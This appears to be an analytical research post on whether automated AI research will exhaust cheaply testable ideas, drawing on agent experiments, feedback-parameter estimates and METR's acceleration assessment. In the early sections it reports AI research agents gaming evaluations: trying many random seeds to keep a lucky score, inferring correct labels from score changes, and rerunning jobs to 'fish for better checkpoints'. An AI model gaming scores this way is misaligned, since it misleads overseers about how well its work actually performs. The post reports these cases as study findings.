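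The automated researchers at Anthropic achieved a far larger gain on their small problem, and then a failure at larger scale. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 a problem from AI safety. A weak model labels some data, imperfectly, and the task is to train a stronger model on these labels so that it performs as well as if the labels had been correct. The score is

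performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where each term is a model's accuracy, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the strong model when trained on correct labels. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it has reached the ceiling. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion, so each training run took less than two hours.

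Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23 on a dataset of preferences between chat responses. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents because they were free to invent new methods and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some abused the unlimited scoring by trying many random seeds and keeping whichever happened to score best, or by changing one answer at a time to learn the correct label from the change in score.

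The team then tried two of the agents' methods on new data, allowing only their settings to change. The best one worked on both mathematics and coding problems. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried one of the top methods, which had scored 0.78 on the small problem, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they did not extract the model's preferences well enough, since they tried only one way of asking for them. A single attempt can't establish how often methods transfer, but it shows how a method can depend on features of the models and data on which the agents found it.

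In the same experiments, most methods that used reinforcement learning or learning from examples in the prompt failed because the small models were not capable enough. These methods might work on larger models, but a count of the ideas that transfer from small models to larger ones would leave them out.

### Tuning known methods and finding new ones

Agents have done best where they could recombine and adjust methods that others had invented. Prime Intellect tested this in May 2026 on the optimiser track of the nanoGPT speedrun (*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, 2026). Agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 runs in two weeks, using 14,000 hours on H200 chips. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, 60 fewer than the human record at the time.

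In one phase, the company required every idea to pass a novelty check so that the agents couldn't simply combine published methods. None of the resulting ideas improved on the baseline. The agents made progress again once they could use public records. A central part of the final solution came from a human contestant's proposal, which the Opus agent noticed only because someone restarted it after it had stopped working.

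Poor testing may explain part of this failure. Prime Intellect found that the agents often tried a new optimiser without retuning the learning rate, or stopped a run before the learning rate had fallen. Like the inadequate tests described earlier, these mistakes make new ideas look worse than they are. Established methods are less affected because they have had years of tuning.

Epoch AI designed InnovationEval so that tuning alone would not be enough. It tests whether an agent can match a recent human discovery without having seen it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes early results. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method to improve on, and no internet access.

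Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying older methods it had access to, but its method slowed training. Both agents also repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". At equal running times and without the gains from these reruns, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain.

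Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so Epoch AI could use them to test implementation separately from coming up with the idea. GPT-6 Astra did best, by building on a partial version of SDPO that it remembered. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, nor did Fable 5 when given the paper's text. If an agent gives up on a proven method after a few failed experiments, it would presumably give up on an unproven one at least as readily.

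InnovationEval so far covers one discovery, selected after it had succeeded. We don't know how many human teams would have found SDPO, or something as good, in the same 3,000 hours. Still, InnovationEval and the novelty phase at Prime Intellect together suggest that agents in 2026 could use up a stock of known but unused ideas much faster than they could add to it. This is further evidence that q, the number of new cheap doublings that each discovery opens up, is low for current systems.

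The nine agents at Anthropic are a partial exception, because they invented methods that the team had expected to fail, including some that the team found alien. They did so only after people had assigned each agent a different research direction, which also helped the group improve faster and reach a higher score. Without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as training a model on its own labels. A company could therefore postpone apparent depletion with almost no effort by giving its agents different starting directions.

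### A fixed target and a moving one

The speedrun's target never changes, so each record makes the next test cheaper, which favours continued progress. At $2.50 an hour for an H100, one full run cost about $15 in May 2024 and costs about 4 cents now, not counting set-up. That is a cost pass-through (θ) of 1, whereas frontier tests may not get cheaper in this way. A stall in the speedrun would have been a bad sign for AI research in general, but its continued progress is weaker evidence because its tests kept getting cheaper.

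In one respect, a fixed target makes depletion look worse than it would be at the frontier. A better way to handle long documents, or to train a model that already reasons well, does not help in a contest to reach a loss of 3.28, but frontier researchers can use such ideas. They also meet new problems as their models improve. The score in Anthropic's experiment cannot exceed 1 by definition, so agents that had reached 0.97 had little room to improve, however many good ideas they still had.

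The contest also borrowed from a much larger field. By METR's classification, techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made the speedrun 6.7 times as fast between May 2024 and March 2026. Adapted techniques contributed a further factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest a factor of only 1.6, or about 14% of the progress measured in doublings. If automated researchers did all AI research, they would have no outside field supplying new techniques, so once they had used the existing literature they would have to invent the rest themselves. METR estimates that each 1% improvement took about eight times as much work to invent as to borrow.

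## What measured progress says about depletion

For AI research as a whole, forecasters have estimates of the feedback parameter r based on past progress. Since autumn 2026, they have also had figures from inside the leading companies.

### Estimates of r from the past

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated r in 2025 for Forethought by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. They took the efficiency growth rate from studies of how fast the compute needed for a fixed result had fallen. This varied greatly between fields. The compute needed halved every 16 months for image recognition, every four to six months for translation, and every 25 days for the video game Dota. In a survey of algorithms in general, nearly half of the types had barely improved on large problems.

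For language models, one study estimated that training efficiency doubles every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Another found that the cost of running a model of given quality had halved every 3.6 months. Eth and Davidson chose an estimate of 6 months, because the first figure leaves out improvements made after pretraining and the second includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins.

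If software doubles every six months, r is above 1 unless research effort doubles at least as often. Eth and Davidson measured effort by the number of human researchers, which probably grew more slowly. They concluded that software progress would probably accelerate after full automation. Forethought's later simulation starts from an r of 1.2, and Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research.

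Measuring research effort by counting people is weak because it ignores compute. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill objected in 2025 that allowing for compute cuts the effective value of r about threefold. For example, suppose that software and experiment compute both double every six months and the research workforce doubles every year. Counting people alone, r is 2. If labour and compute have equal weight, effort grows by 1.5 doublings a year and r is 1.33. On fixed hardware, automation increases only the labour half of effort, so the value to compare with the threshold is half of 1.33, or 0.67. Allowing for compute therefore moves the estimate from well above the threshold to well below it. The result depends on how much weight compute deserves and how far labour can replace it, and Whitfill and Wu's estimates of how far labour can replace compute conflict.

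In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli questions treating research effort as a single quantity. The standard law implies that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli doubts that any number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's model therefore divides research into tasks that all have to get done. AI can improve in capability, the share of tasks it can perform, or in efficiency, the amount of work it does per chip on those tasks. Each kind of improvement has its own version of r, and a software intelligence explosion requires both to exceed 1. Efficiency gains alone are not enough because people still have to do the remaining tasks. With the degree of substitution that Tadepalli assumes (σ = 0.61), automating half the tasks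 can raise research output at most sixfold, however much AI labour is available, and automating nine tenths can raise it at most about 370-fold. Capability gains alone are also not enough, because they only spread the same chips over more tasks.

Tadepalli measured capability with METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with 50% reliability. This horizon has doubled every four to seven months. The resulting estimates of r are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations. The share was 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

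The 49% figure mostly reflects how little is known about efficiency progress. It also leaves out experiment compute and includes only self-sustaining acceleration, so a temporary boom would count as a failure. The model keeps β constant, so no simulation could have ended because the cheaply testable ideas ran out.

### What an average hides

An r estimated from past data reflects the ideas researchers have already found, but the forecast depends on the ideas that remain. Suppose a field began with ten doublings of cheaply testable ideas and human researchers have used up six. If the hit rate fell in proportion to what was left, it is now 40% of its initial level, and effort had to grow 2.5-fold to keep progress steady. That is 1.3 doublings of effort for six doublings of software, so the measured r is 4.5. The r measured over only the last two of those six doublings would be 3.4.

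Both figures suggest a powerful explosion, but with four doublings left, the current r has already fallen to 2.8 (taking λ as 1), and it reaches 1 after another 2.6 doublings. If the company automated its research now, progress would accelerate for less than three doublings and then slow.

Growing compute can hide depletion completely. If researchers find one doubling's worth of cheaply testable ideas a year, and larger experiment budgets bring another doubling's worth within reach each year, the stock stays the same size and the hit rate doesn't fall. Ideas then don't appear to be getting harder to find, but the stock starts to shrink as soon as the company stops adding chips. An average of past progress can also overstate depletion if it covers a period when one set of ideas was nearly exhausted and a breakthrough has since opened up another.

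### Correcting for larger training runs

Scale-dependent improvements also inflate r, because training runs kept growing after researchers found the improvements. This bias is easier to correct, as Davidson (2026) shows with made-up numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*

The size of the error depends on how much compute grows between the two algorithms being compared. In Davidson's example, a company trains its best 2025 model with 10^25 operations and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. The 2025 algorithms would need 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so the apparent gain is 3.3-fold, which Davidson rounds to 3. To remove the effect of the larger run, the company trains a second model with the 2026 algorithms but only 10^25 operations. The 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match this smaller model, so the gain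 at the old scale is 2.5-fold.

Davidson thinks the correction is small in practice because companies probably compare their new algorithms with fairly recent ones, which leaves little time for compute to grow. In the example, the gain falls from 1.7 doublings to 1.3, which lowers r by about a quarter. If the company compared its algorithms every three months instead of every year, and each quarter's ideas contributed equally, r would fall by only about 7%.

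A reduction of a quarter still matters because the estimates are so close to the threshold. It would lower Forethought's estimate from 1.2 to 0.9 and, if Tadepalli's estimate for efficiency contains the same bias, lower that from 1.07 to 0.8. Forethought's earlier correction for fixed hardware was much larger, cutting r from about 3 to 1.7, because it compared trends over several years. Studies that measure modern algorithms against those of a decade ago need the largest correction.

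Davidson's method also corrects only for the size of the final training run. The company found its 2026 algorithms with its 2026 budget for experiments. Retraining with 10^25 operations shows how much those algorithms would help on the old hardware, but not whether anyone could have found them using that hardware.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

The most direct evidence about the present is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a news summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and AI use.

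Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

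METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. The acceleration therefore comes from AI helping human researchers. The full automation that the depletion argument assumes hasn't happened yet.

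*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This does not rule out depletion, because in the earlier example, where the stock of cheaply testable ideas is worth six doublings, nothing prevents acceleration for the first 22 months.

The public can't check most of these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

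In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who is at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates how much more research labour it would take to double the pace of progress. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as software, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this range to two to three times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Software research needs both labour and experiments. If these have equal weight, labour must increase four- to ninefold, which is the square of the software speed-up.

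Diminishing returns raise the figure. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the company hires people at about the same rate as before, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months the necessary increase is about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelvefold.

If that self-report is right, twelve times the labour has made software progress two to three times as fast, which implies a labour exponent (λ) of roughly 0.3 to 0.45. At that exponent, a stock of cheaply testable ideas worth six doublings would raise the speed of progress by at most about a quarter before progress began to slow, compared with a nearly sixfold increase when λ is 1. The true exponent may be higher, because some of the extra labour has gone into making up for harder ideas. Extra labour also probably speeds up work on cheaply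 testable ideas more than it speeds up research as a whole. But the Anthropic figures give little support to the version of the depletion forecast in which an enormous boom precedes the stall.

### The loss curves

A second set of figures comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

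According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the old rate and about one year at the new one.

However, the old rate is a poor guide to normal progress. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered loss by 0.08, about as much as the fitted line falls over the whole period before the break. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was then little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. So the factor of seven compares 2026 with a period when OpenAI's pretraining had nearly stopped improving.

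Part of that flat stretch may also be a measurement artefact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, so loss per token rises even for an equally good model. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. Toby Ord suspects that the measurement could explain the shape of the whole curve. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI concedes that the test sample is small.

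On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer responded with the company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which shows loss falling over time at Anthropic too. The levels of the two curves can't be compared if the companies use different tokens and test data. Kaplan also warns that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning.

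A single curve can be misleading evidence of depletion. In 2025, progress in OpenAI's pretraining paused, but gains from reinforcement learning on reasoning more than made up for it. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was rising faster than before, with a 90% acceleration that Epoch AI dates to April 2024. Someone who tracked only OpenAI's pretraining loss could have wrongly concluded that progress had stalled for lack of ideas.

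### Other explanations for the acceleration

The OpenAI figures may have little to do with automated research. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) argues that they match what the public already knew. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In March 2026, around the time of the break in the curve, its president Greg Brockman described a new model, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used chips it couldn't exploit earlier. gw doesn't claim this is certain, but considers it the default explanation.

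By a rough calculation, extra compute could account for much of the fall. In the experiments with the optimiser Muon, a 2% difference in loss corresponded to a difference of about 40% in compute. At that rate, a fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 corresponds to about a 20-fold increase in compute. Frontier training compute has grown by about two doublings a year, so a company that had fallen two years behind would need a 16-fold increase to catch up. This relation between loss and compute comes from far smaller models trained on different text, and might be very different at this scale, so the close match is partly luck. But the calculation shows that we can't tell from loss alone how much software has improved.

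Reinforcement learning is the main alternative to AI assistance as an explanation for Anthropic's faster progress. Commenting on METR's assessment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread dating from 2024), nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a new acceleration on top of the one from reasoning models, the frontier might now be moving at four times its original speed. Instead, each company has doubled its speed once. Anthropic's speedup may therefore come from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning, a year or more after OpenAI did.

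METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers fits this explanation. METR's judgement that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration counts against it, but that judgement draws on evidence that outsiders cannot examine.

The timing of one unusually strong group of models also matters. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replotted the Anthropic scores and found that a one-off jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a rise at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits about as well as a single faster trend. METR had argued against a jump with no change in slope.

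Neither delayed pretraining nor reinforcement learning explains both companies' figures. The backlog that gw describes is specific to OpenAI, and reinforcement learning can't lower a loss that developers measure before the reinforcement learning begins. AI assistance could explain both figures, which counts somewhat in its favour, but it wouldn't be surprising if the two companies' figures had separate causes.

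These explanations also make a future slowdown harder to interpret. If OpenAI is clearing a backlog, its loss curve will flatten when the backlog is gone, whether or not cheaply testable ideas are running out. In that case, a slowdown in 2027 would not be evidence of depletion.

### Why acceleration cannot decide the question

Suppose instead that AI assistance caused the acceleration of 2026. Both the depletion argument and the theory of a lasting software intelligence explosion predict an early acceleration. We can compare their predictions using the cheap-stock model from earlier, with six doublings, a λ of 1 and a starting speed of one doubling a year. The explosion theory starts with the same net feedback, 0.76, but holds it constant.

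| Months since automation | Speed with a cheap stock of 6 doublings (start = 1) | Speed with constant net feedback (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 18 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 21 | 5.2 | 12.7 |
| 24 | 4.9, and falling | Past the point where the equation gives infinity |

After a year, the two predictions differ by about 4%. METR's interval for Anthropic runs from about 20% below its estimate to nearly 50% above it, so a measurement that imprecise could not distinguish them. The difference would still fall within the error after 18 months. It becomes unmistakable at about 21 months, when the boom in the cheap-stock case is within two months of its peak.

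Looking for a change in the rate of acceleration is of limited help in detecting depletion. METR's figure gives a single slope for a whole year, so it can't show whether progress was still speeding up at the end of that year. In a company that also works on ideas that are expensive to test, the feedback can strengthen for more than a year before the stock of cheaply testable ideas runs out, as the earlier example of a whole research programme showed.

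Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the same starting figures are also consistent with a peak followed by a decline. Choosing between these forecasts requires information about where the gains are coming from.

### Measurements that could decide it

AI companies could get this information from their own records of experiments, by sorting the results according to the compute each test used.

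| Measurement | If the cheap ideas are running out | If they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per experiment, by size of experiment | Falls much faster among small experiments than large ones | Falls at a similar rate at every size |
| Share of adopted gains first found in small runs | Rises during the boom, then falls | Stays high |
| Smallest informative scale of new ideas | Rises | Stays level or falls |
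| New algorithms rerun with old amounts of compute | Gains shrink year by year at small scale but not at the frontier | Gains continue at both |

The gain per experiment would give the earliest warning. To calculate it, a company divides the total doublings from the ideas it adopted by the number of tests, including failures. In the example with a stock of cheaply testable ideas, this figure has halved by the time the speed of progress has quadrupled, nearly four months before the peak. Ordinary diminishing returns also lower the figure, so a fall alone would not be conclusive. With constant net feedback, it would fall by 39% over the same three doublings, instead of 50%. Comparing small experiments with large ones is more informative, because an unusually steep fall among the small ones would point to a shortage of cheaply testable ideas in particular. The company would also have to exclude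 repeated and badly run tests, or it might mistake poor testing by its agents for depletion.

The share of gains from small runs is easier to collect, but it is better for explaining a slowdown than for predicting one. In the example with two streams, cheaply testable ideas supply a third of progress at the start and about three quarters at the peak, and their share begins to fall only after the slowdown has begun. For each gain, a company should record the size of the smallest run in which the benefit was visible. If it recorded the size of the run its researchers happened to use, the share would fall whenever the company bought more chips.

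A team would track the smallest informative scale by repeating the comparison between each adopted idea and the old method in smaller and smaller runs until noise hid the difference. The trend in that scale would also give an estimate of the cost pass-through (θ). For example, if software efficiency has risen 16-fold and similar ideas now need a quarter as much compute to test, θ is 0.5.

If a company runs large tests only on ideas that have passed small ones, its records will leave out ideas that work only at scale, and the smallest informative scale will look lower than it is. A company could avoid this by also running large tests on a few rejected ideas chosen at random. The share that worked would help it estimate how many good ideas its small tests miss. This is the most expensive item on the list, but the only one that gives direct evidence about the stock of ideas that are expensive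 to test.

For the reruns, a company would use Davidson's method, training with new algorithms and an old amount of compute, but at several sizes instead of one. In Davidson's example, a rerun at the previous year's scale costs a third as much as the frontier model, and the smaller ones would cost very little. Researchers would have to retune the settings at each size. If each year's new algorithms helped small runs less than the previous year's did, but helped frontier runs as much as ever, progress would be shifting to ideas that need scale. The company would still have to check the smallest informative scale to find out whether those ideas also need large tests.

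Davidson has asked AI companies to publish the results of such reruns. Some relevant evidence already exists. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks at Anthropic but could not describe them. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers. But a table of gains sorted only by experiment size would help competitors much less than a description of the ideas would, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both now published loss curves that they used to keep private.
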